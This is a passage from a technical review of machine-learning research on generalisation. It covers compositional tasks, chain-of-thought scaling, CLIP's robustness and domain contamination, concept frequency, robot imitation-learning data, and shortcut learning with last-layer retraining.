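In the experiments, the amount of data required grew as the number of tokens to the power of 2.26. Ten times as many tokens therefore require about 180 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows a thousandfold. For a three-step task, the exponent was 2.58. The exponents hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not slow the growth in required data.

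The tables are random in order to rule out other ways to generalise. If f₁ were addition, a model that had learned that order doesn't matter could work out BA from AB. If both steps used the same operation, data about one step would help the model learn the other. Chang and colleagues list both as separate mechanisms that can work outside the coverage.

Larger models have shown a similar weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after further training on invented facts, failed to combine two of these facts when they did not write out the intermediate step. Under the same condition, they could succeed when one of the two facts was real, possibly because real facts appear in many more contexts in the pre-training data.

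### Different sequences that compute the same function

Chang and colleagues tested new inputs to a fixed task, while Pruthi and colleagues changed the task in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Each of their inputs lists operations, followed by the text to apply them to. They found that lists of operations that look new are often less new than they appear.

Given a string of letters, the operation "sort" puts them in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first of the tied letters.

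| Sequence | Result for "planet" | Result for "pencil" |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |
| Mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| Filter, mode, sort | a | e |

The first two sequences give the same result for every string, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent and a single letter is already sorted. A model trained on one of them can do the other without computing anything new. "Filter, mode, sort" gives the same result as them for only some strings. For strings of six different letters, it always does so when the alphabetically first letter is a vowel, which is true of about 35% of such strings.

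Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on 80% of the possible sequences of operations of a given length and tested them on the rest. In one set of tests, the operations were six random one-to-one mappings, each replacing every letter with another according to a fixed table. Different sequences of these mappings almost never compute the same function. At every length from two to six operations, models that answered directly learned the training sequences perfectly but got 0% of the new ones right, while models that worked step by step were nearly perfect.

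The researchers then padded the sequences with an operation that does nothing. This created many equivalent sequences that differed only in where the padding was, and the direct models became nearly perfect too.

They also varied the amount of equivalence, using six string operations that included the three above. They counted two sequences as equivalent if their results matched on at least 1% of random strings. The table shows a direct model's accuracy on new sequences of six operations.

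| New sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy stops at about 80% partly because some equivalences hold for only some strings. The 1% agreement threshold is useful because even weak equivalences affect accuracy. With a 95% threshold, accuracy was 84% even when training contained no equivalents by that standard, because many weaker ones remained.

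Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test sequence should count as new only if its overall function differs from that of every training sequence. By this standard of functional novelty, testing on a random split of sequences can greatly overestimate what direct models can do. A model that treats equivalent sequences alike has learned something useful, such as that sorting before "mode" doesn't change the result, but its success doesn't show that it can compute a function that was absent from training.

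### A test on real programs

The researchers also tested whether equivalence matters for real code, using LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with several solutions each. The model had to predict a program's output. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on datasets of equal size, which included four solutions per problem for all nine problems, for only five of the problems, or for none.

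For most problems, accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it didn't. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model wasn't just matching names to outputs. Accuracy on a few problems improved even without such solutions in training.

This is weaker evidence than the tests on letters, because solutions to the same problem may also use similar code, and the researchers could not control the programs' length or structure. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement, and they leave open whether their findings extend beyond simple sequences to operations arranged in branches or hierarchies.

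### Whether larger scale is enough

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about networks that write no intermediate steps. For each task, they made a small network by adding together the weights of a few modules from a larger set. They then trained an ordinary feedforward network to reproduce the small network's outputs, given an input and a description of the task.

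With more training tasks and larger networks, performance on new tasks became nearly perfect. When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the best networks explained 95–100% of the variation in the outputs for new tasks, even when the only description of a task was a set of examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that the number of neurons needed to approximate all the tasks grows only linearly with the number of modules, while memorising every task would take exponentially many. Their proof does not guarantee that training will find such a solution.

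Scaling worked only when the training data had suitable coverage. Performance dropped when a module was missing from training, when one group of modules never appeared with the others, or when some modules were rare. This fits Uselis and colleagues' finding that varied combinations matter more than the amount of data.

Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored zero even though all six random mappings appeared in many training sequences, so missing modules can't explain the failure. Two differences from Redhardt and colleagues' experiments probably matter more. First, Redhardt and colleagues add their modules together, so a new task is a blend that resembles familiar blends, and a nearly correct output scores nearly full marks. In a chain of random mappings, one wrong letter at any step makes the final answer wrong. Second, six mappings, each used at most once, allow at most 720 sequences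 of any one length, while some of Redhardt and colleagues' task families contain about a million tasks. Direct models might therefore learn to chain random mappings if they trained on far more sequences. A larger network alone did not help in Pruthi and colleagues' tests.

### Distance from the training programs

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested models on writing programs instead of running them. They generated about seven million arithmetic programs with up to six operators. A model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them. The researchers measured the distance between programs both by the structure of their code and by the shape of the curve their outputs trace.

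They trained models on programs near the centre of one of these two spaces, then tested them on programs farther out. In the code-structure space, first-attempt success fell from 18.8% on new programs near the centre to 13.0% on those farther out. In the behaviour space, it was 13.1% in both regions. The models could thus produce unfamiliar curves as long as the code that generated them resembled the training code.

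The choice of training programs also mattered. A model trained on programs chosen for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of new problems chosen the same way, but only about 10% of problems chosen for varied structure or for variety in both structure and behaviour. A model trained on programs chosen for variety in both solved about 19% of each of the three kinds of problem.

When the test problems came from a different distribution than the training programs, the programs that models found were on average closer to a training example than the ones they missed. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models mostly interpolate between known programs, but the evidence is only a correlation. Some outlying programs were longer than any in training and may be harder for reasons other than distance. The models had at most eight layers and wrote out no reasoning before the program, unlike many current coding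 systems.

### Why writing out steps reduces the coverage needed

If the training data show every intermediate result, a model can learn each operation separately. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, calculated how many tasks this takes. Suppose a task has T steps with D options for each, so that there are Dᵀ possible tasks. It is then enough for every option to appear at every step at least once. After n random training tasks, a particular option is missing from a particular step with probability (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/D). There are DT such possible gaps, so the chance of any gap is at most DT·e^(−n/D). This is no more than 1% when

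n ≥ D ln(100DT).

For seven steps with 15 options each, about 139 training tasks are enough, although there are 171 million possible tasks.

The researchers tested this idea on strings of 15 bits. The model had to infer from examples which seven positions counted, then determine whether a new string had an odd number of ones in those positions. There are 6,435 ways to choose the positions. After training on about 122 of them, models that wrote out the running result after each position were more than 95% accurate on the others. In a simpler version with ten bits and two positions, models that wrote only the answer stayed slightly above chance, no matter how many choices they trained on.

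Written steps also helped with Chang and colleagues' random tables, where the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76. It can't stay below 2 as the set of tokens keeps growing, because each random table has n² entries and a model can't predict the ones missing from its training data. But the exponent became nearly the same for tasks with two, three and five steps, instead of rising with the number of steps.

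In chain-of-thought reasoning, a wrong final answer requires an error in at least one step, so its probability is at most the sum of the steps' error probabilities. For example, nine steps with a 1% error rate each give a wrong answer at most 9% of the time. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a bound of this form on the loss, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The same network performs every step, so examples of one step can help with the others.

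Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, was fine-tuned on sequences of five operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. The table gives its accuracy on new sequences.

| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps, written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps, final answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

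In another test, one operation appeared in training only in one-step sequences. Depending on the operation, the model still got 67–87% of nine-step sequences right when it wrote out its steps.

### Where written steps still fail

Accuracy in the table falls faster than it would if the error rate per step were constant. A score of 99.3% on three steps implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step. At that rate, accuracy on nine steps would be 98%, but it is 79%, so each step must become less reliable in longer tasks. A likely reason is that the model copies out the remaining operations at every step, and a nine-step list is longer than any in its training data. Liang and colleagues' bound includes an extra term for cases where the steps themselves differ from those in training.

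The written steps also have to contain everything the next step needs. When Liang and colleagues left out the remaining operations and the current input from these steps, average accuracy on seven-step sequences fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Another requirement is that operations appear in the right places. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ Qⱼ(i) ln(Qⱼ(i)/Pⱼ(i)),

where k is the length of the sequence, and Pⱼ(i) and Qⱼ(i) are the shares of training and test sequences that have operation i in position j. Suppose sequences consist of two operations, A and B, and B comes first in 10% of training sequences but 90% of test sequences. Each position then contributes 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76, so D_pos is 1.76. It would be 0 if the shares were equal and infinite if B never came first in training. A second measure, D_pair, does the same for pairs of neighbouring operations.

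As D_pos rose, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. For random mappings, changing which operations were neighbours reduced accuracy only slightly unless some pairs were missing from training altogether. Abedsoltan and colleagues found a similar contrast in a task with ten bits and three hidden positions, listed in order. When training never included positions 4 and 6 together, accuracy on tasks with both was 96.2%. When position 5 never came second in the list during training, accuracy on tasks where it did was 45.6%, about chance, although position 5 had appeared elsewhere in the list.

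Some tasks remain difficult because they use the same input in more than one step. If x₂ also affects the second step of Chang and colleagues' task, AB and CD are no longer interchangeable, even when they lead to the same intermediate value. Models that answered directly failed to master this task even when the training data included nearly every possible combination. Much longer training raised accuracy to 96%, but the model still represented the same intermediate value differently for each x₂. Writing out the intermediate value improved accuracy but did not solve the problem.

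A model can also write wrong steps and still give the right final answer. Pruthi and colleagues observed this when different sequences of string operations produced the same result, which gave the models a shortcut to the answer. With random mappings, which offered no shortcuts, accuracy was identical on the steps and the final answer.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Each training text gave a random starting board and then a list of moves. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards but failed on a board one move from the solution, and it assigned its first mistakes a probability above 97%.

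Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million starting boards probably include none. However, every training solution ends with a winning move, so the model was trained on a million winning moves, though almost certainly never as the first move. The training texts also never showed the board just before the winning move, because they recorded the moves and not the resulting positions.

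## What broader training data changes

With the small, artificial datasets described so far, researchers knew exactly what each model was trained on. Models trained on web-scale data look much more robust, but it is hard to know what their data contain. They may succeed in seemingly new domains because their representations carry over to domains missing from training, or because those domains were in the training data all along. A developer whose system will handle inputs that are rare on the web, such as scans from a new kind of medical machine, can take this success as a good sign only if the first explanation is right.

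### CLIP and the search for a cause

CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify images without further training. It turns the image and a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors, then picks the class whose vector best matches the image's. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses about 6.

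In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained some networks on the photographs with these captions and others on the same photographs with class labels. At the same accuracy on ordinary test images, the two kinds of network were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

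Fang and colleagues also trained a network on a more varied set of 15 million Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. The network was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness (accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict). Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but they didn't establish which property of the distribution mattered.

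### Removing near-duplicates

Web data may have contained the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) checked this for ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 35% of the sketches that had no similar picture in LAION.

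The researchers then made LAION as dissimilar to the test sketches as ImageNet is. For each sketch, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary test images would get about 14% on the sketches. The removed images therefore explained about 5 of the 36 points of CLIP's advantage.

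This procedure removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch, but left many other sketches in the training data. The researchers noted that CLIP might still have learned to recognise a sketched dog by combining sketches of cats with photographs of dogs.

### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole domain from the training data. They were concerned about domain contamination, which occurs when the training data includes examples from a domain that a test assumes to be new. They distinguished natural images, which are mostly photographs and keep fine textures, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art, which have flat or simplified textures. They classed mixtures and borderline cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, as "ambiguous".

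One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, and the team trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of them. They used one classifier to select natural images and another to select renditions, setting each confidence threshold so that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct. At these thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation set, which was acceptable because the datasets had to be clean but didn't have to be complete. The researchers obtained 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, which has about 200 million images.

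The table gives the estimated share of renditions in three training sets. The strict threshold gives a lower bound, and the default threshold gives a more balanced estimate.

| Training set | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, duplicates removed | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION after the 2023 removal of similar images | 6.4% | 11.8% |

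The 2023 experiment had therefore left at least 11 million renditions in the training data. Test sets also contained images in the wrong style. In DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 kinds of object in several styles, the default classifiers labelled 14% of the "paintings" as natural images. The researchers cleaned the test sets with the same strict classifiers.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

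| Training images | Natural test images | Test renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

On most test sets of renditions, which include sketches and paintings, a CLIP model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on an equally large random sample. It was no less accurate on natural images. The ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so the researchers expect it to hold for larger datasets.

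For renditions, this is strong evidence that much of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from domain contamination. The researchers did not match the objects in their datasets, so LAION-Natural may contain fewer pictures of some test classes. But if that were the main cause, accuracy on natural images would probably have fallen too. Any renditions the classifier missed would have helped the model trained on natural images, so a perfectly clean training set might give less than 17.8%.

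However, the paper's claim that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalisation is too broad. On test sets of natural images, some of which have unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, the model trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION. Training on renditions therefore can't explain CLIP's robustness on these test sets. Coverage still might, because the experiment did not remove natural images with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from the training data.

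### What carries over between domains

An accuracy of 17.8% on renditions is far above chance, which is below 1% with hundreds of classes, so some of what models learn from natural images carries over to renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The researchers suggest that models learn some features from natural images that are also useful for renditions, so relatively few renditions are then enough. Still, adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a far larger number of natural images. Adding renditions improved accuracy on natural images only slightly.

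When the total number of images was fixed, mixtures of renditions and natural images did best across the two domains. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as 1:3 to 1:1, but a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1, so only 1:1 is in both ranges. A developer whose users mostly send photographs would probably want fewer renditions than that, since the best ratio was judged on both domains.

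When data from the target domain is unavailable, data from other domains can partly replace it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size but different mixtures of styles, and tested them all on sketches of the same classes (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*).

| Training data | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
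| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All of these styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

The four other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple "Quickdraw" doodles) closed about 43% of the gap between the first and last rows, so a varied training set produced a representation that partly carried over to an unseen style. But when Quickdraw was the unseen style, the models failed even after training on all the others. Kempf and colleagues found that generalisation was weak where the network's intermediate layers shared few features between the new domain and the familiar ones. The overall pattern also held with other encoder designs and with the loss used in SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP.

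In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a trained CLIP model forget domains, which takes much less compute than retraining it without them. They trained the model to make its representations of DomainNet pictures indistinguishable from its representations of random noise, while continuing its ordinary training on other captioned images. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model given only the ordinary training.

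This is weaker evidence than training from scratch, because the procedure also reduced accuracy more generally. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs and from 52.0% to 48.8% on ImageNet. It fell by less than one percentage point on ImageNet-Sketch, so the model had not lost its general ability to classify sketches.

Language models have a similar problem when their training text contains reworded benchmark questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines these "semantic duplicates". The researchers think they underestimated how common the duplicates are, because they could not search a full pre-training corpus and developers now often create rephrased text on purpose. They also acknowledge that shallow generalisation may matter less than they fear, since language models are useful in practice.

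### How often a concept appears

Contamination experiments test whether something was in the training data, but how often it appears matters too. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five training sets of captioned images. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

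On average, performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time a concept's frequency was multiplied by a given factor:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of images).

If b is 10 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 images of a concept adds 10 points. The next 10 points take 9,000 more images, and the 10 after that take another 90,000.

Models might be more accurate on common concepts only because the training data is more likely to contain near-duplicates of the test pictures for those concepts. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a training set of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate overall, but it was still more accurate on concepts that appeared more often in its training data. They found the same relationship in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and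 captions.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Collecting more web data in the usual way may not change this much, because the same concepts tended to be common or rare across datasets, with correlations between concept frequencies of 0.63 to 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, so accuracy on a concept depends on the model as well as the concept's frequency.

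Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a wormsnake is difficult to tell from other small snakes even with many images. A concept with a million images probably also appears in more places, styles and poses than one with a hundred, so frequency reflects variety as well as quantity.

### Environments and demonstrations in robot learning

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the amount and variety of training data separately. People used a hand-held gripper that recorded their movements to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers trained robots on these demonstrations and tested them with objects and in environments absent from the training data. The project used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials.

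Robots trained in more environments did better in new ones even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. More demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. In one test with 16 environments and four objects in each, researchers varied the total from 64 to 6,400 demonstrations, and performance levelled off at about 800. When each environment had one object of its own, performance levelled off at 50 demonstrations per environment, which made 400 in total for 8 environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

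The researchers therefore recommend 32 environments with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per environment. Robots trained on about this much variety succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks in new environments with new objects of the same type. Four people collected the data for two of the tasks in one afternoon.

Further improvement takes many more environments and objects. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of environment-object pairs. For the mouse task, robots trained on 32 pairs scored 0.93 out of 1, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many. The researchers did not test this prediction and fitted the curve to only six points.

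These results also depend on earlier training. The robot's visual network was a pre-trained DINOv2, and the researchers adjusted all of its parameters during robot training. The robot scored 0.90 on pouring water, compared with 0.03 when the same network design was trained from scratch. So 32 environments were enough only for a network that had already been trained on a very wide range of images.

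### Materials and records

Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, compares the number of materials in a database with the number of records. The October study concerns crystals whose refractive index changes in an electric field, which engineers use to convert electronic signals into optical ones. A language model and other software extracted measurements from published papers, and Datta trained a model to predict the strength of the effect.

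To test it, Datta removed every record of one material, trained on the rest and predicted the missing values. The test counted as a success if the model's average error was lower than the error from always predicting the training mean. Datta repeated this for each material with at least three relevant records, at four stages of the database's growth.

| Stage | Records | Materials | Share of the most common material | Successful predictions |
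|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 367 | 10 | 56% | 1 of 4 materials |
| Merged | 517 | 15 | 41% | 6 of 8 |
| Rebuilt | 400 | 19 | 34% | 8 of 10 |
| Latest | 448 | 22 | 33% | 9 of 13 |

The number of successes rose with the number of materials, even when the number of records fell from 517 to 400. But the success rate fell from 80% to 69% at the last stage. Datta attributes this drop to new materials in the test that had few records.

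Datta states that this trend does not prove coverage was the cause. The set of papers, the list of recognised materials and the software that checked the extracted values also changed between stages. Better checking alone could have improved the predictions. To control for these changes, Datta proposes training on different numbers of materials from one fixed database.

The measurements are also uncertain. When Datta checked the software's output against values read by hand from 16 papers, only about half of the extracted records were correct in every field. Several of the tested materials had only three to five records, and predicting the mean is an easy baseline to beat. The robot experiments are much better evidence that variety matters more than quantity, because the researchers controlled both.

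### When added data dilutes or harms

Extra data can be useless if it has little to do with the inputs the system will receive. In 2023 experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the half of a 200-million-image training set that was least similar to a test set, and CLIP's accuracy on that test rose slightly. They concluded that the dissimilar images had acted like noise. They also selected 100 million images using six test sets, and a model trained on these roughly matched one trained on all 200 million. But this selection relied on knowing the test images. A developer who discarded images without knowing what the system would receive might remove the only examples of a domain it later has to handle.

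Nguyen and colleagues, whose work Mayilvahanan and colleagues discuss, found that a model trained on a mixture of two data sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Adding a less suitable source can therefore lower robustness even though the dataset grows.

Partial coverage of a new domain can be worse than none. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on natural images and four other styles classified 30.1% of the test sketches correctly. Adding sketches of other classes that were also possible answers in the test lowered this to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. For example, adding sketches of cats to help a model recognise sketched dogs may instead teach it to label those dogs as cats. When they replaced the added sketches with sketches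 of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

Later training on a narrow dataset can also undo some of the benefit of broad pre-training. Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Performance got worse on the datasets that differed more from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between performance and a combined measure of image and class-name novelty. The correlation was −0.61 for class names alone and only −0.10 for images alone, so visual novelty by itself was a poor predictor of where fine-tuning would hurt performance.

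## Which features a representation keeps

A network can fail on a new kind of input because its representation lacks a feature the task needs, or because its output layer gives that feature too little weight. A developer who knows which cause applies can decide whether to retrain the whole network or replace only the output layer, which takes far less data and computing time.

### Shortcuts and simple features

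Suppose a classifier trains on 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and the background predicts the animal in 95% of them.

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 950 | 50 |
| Dogs | 50 | 950 |

A rule that uses only the background is 95% accurate on these photographs and on held-out ones from the same source. If cats and dogs are each indoors half the time in deployment, its accuracy drops to 50%, because it gets every outdoor cat and indoor dog wrong. The background is therefore a shortcut. A rule based on the animal's shape would be right every time, and the 100 exceptions in the training data are evidence for that rule.

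Networks often learn the shortcut anyway because of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour features that are easy to learn. In a simple example of how this can happen, the representation consists of two numbers. The shape number is 0.1 for a dog and −0.1 for a cat, while the background number is 1 outdoors and −1 indoors. The shape number is small because outlines are hard to extract early in training, while grass or carpet may fill half the picture. The output layer predicts "dog" if the weighted sum of the two numbers is positive, and both weights start at zero.

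With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, the first step of gradient descent raises the shape weight by ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 and the background weight by ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45. The background then shifts the total by 0.45, while the shape shifts it by only 0.005, so the background already determines the classifier's output.

Learning the background also slows the learning of shape. On its own, the background weight would settle near 2.94, where the classifier gives its answers a probability of 95%. The errors on most photographs are then small, so those photographs hardly change the weights. The next step raises the shape weight by only 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0095, about a fifth of the first increase, and half of this 0.0095 comes from the 100 exceptions. At this step size, the classifier needs about 2,400 steps to get the exceptions right, compared with one step for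 all the other photographs. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) mentions a theory of this effect, called gradient starvation.

A large network may never learn the shape, because it can memorise the 100 exceptions from incidental details, such as a particular sofa. Its training loss then falls almost to zero, but it still classifies new photos of outdoor cats as dogs. The sparsity theorem gives little protection here, because a rule that memorises photos depends on many features.

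### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced a method that can separate the two causes of failure. The method freezes the network except for its last layer, then retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. In the example, this could mean 50 photographs from each cell of the table. The background now matches the animal in exactly half the photographs, so gradient descent starting from zero leaves the background's weight at zero. The shape weight grows, and the new classifier classifies all four groups correctly. If the representation contained only the background, no choice of weights could do better than 50%.

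Kirichenko and colleagues argued that ordinary training often teaches networks the features they need, even when their answers depend on a shortcut. Uselis and Oh's results on Waterbirds, a collection of bird images with land or water backgrounds, support this. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. It was 79.4% with a last layer retrained on the original training data and 93.9% with one retrained on data from the shifted distribution. The representation was the same in both cases, so the output layer caused most of the errors.

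The method works less well when the last representation mixes the needed feature with the shortcut. Suppose the representation is a single number, the sum of the shape and background numbers. It is 1.1 for an outdoor dog, 0.9 for an outdoor cat, −0.9 for an indoor dog and −1.1 for an indoor cat. All four values differ, so the number is enough to identify the animal. But a linear output layer applies only one threshold, and any threshold misclassifies at least one group. A poor result from retraining therefore shows that a linear classifier can't extract the feature from the last representation, but the feature may still be present.

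Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

Developers also have to know what to balance. A hospital that doesn't suspect that the scanner's make is a shortcut won't collect equal numbers of healthy and sick patients scanned on each make. Later researchers reduced the number of group labels the method needs, and some used language models to supply the labels, but a person or a model still has to identify the groups.

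### What earlier layers keep

A later layer can lose information that an earlier one contained, so Uselis and Oh tested whether classifiers should use the last layer's representation. They froze publicly available image networks, mostly ResNets and vision transformers, and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's representation. They then chose the best layer using validation data from the shifted distribution and discarded the later layers. In one set of tests, they trained the classifiers only on the original training data. The table gives these classifiers' worst-group accuracy on three datasets.

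| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces, with few blond men) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (faces, with several shortcuts) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were much smaller for other shifts. They were between two and five percentage points for noisy and distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, about two for silhouettes and for pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and less than one for two other variants of ImageNet.

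These tests can't show whether the last layer had lost a feature, because a classifier trained on the original data may follow the shortcut. Other tests trained the classifiers on plenty of labelled data from the shifted distribution. On Waterbirds, the last layer then did as well as the one before it (93.9% and 94.0%), so it had lost nothing important. With ResNets, the best earlier layer was still ahead by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 on MultiCelebA, which suggests the last layer had lost useful information or made it harder for a classifier to use. With vision transformers, the difference was between −0.2 and 1.3 points on the three datasets tested, so the finding may matter less for them.

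Earlier layers helped most when data from the shifted distribution were scarce. With at most 3% of the available examples, they improved worst-group accuracy by 27.0 points on MultiCelebA, 5.7 on Waterbirds and 3.4 on CelebA.

However, using a better layer did not remove the need for better training data. On MultiCelebA, an earlier layer reached 79.5% with shifted training data but at most 46.0% without it. The best layer also varied between datasets, and choosing it required labelled examples of the shift. A developer without such examples could use the second-to-last layer, which beat the last one on all three datasets in the table.

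To find out why, Uselis and Oh measured how far each layer's representations of test images lie from those of training images in the same group:

sensitivity = |1 − d(training, test) / d(training, training)|,

where d is the average squared distance between pairs. If the average squared distance is 10 among the training pictures of blond men and 13 between those pictures and the test pictures, the sensitivity is 0.3. It is 0 if both averages are the same. For small groups, sensitivity was highest in the last layer and considerably lower in earlier ones.

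Uselis and Oh suggest memorisation as a likely cause of this, but they did not test it directly. The last layer might place 50 familiar outdoor cats among the cats because of details specific to those photographs, and place a new outdoor cat without those details elsewhere. Uselis and Oh also point to neural collapse, in which the last representations of all training examples in a class gather around a single point. This makes the training classes easy to separate but preserves little information about other differences between the examples.

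### How fine-tuning distorts features

Retraining the last layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but developers often fine-tune every parameter to get higher accuracy on a new task. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explained how this can damage previously useful features.

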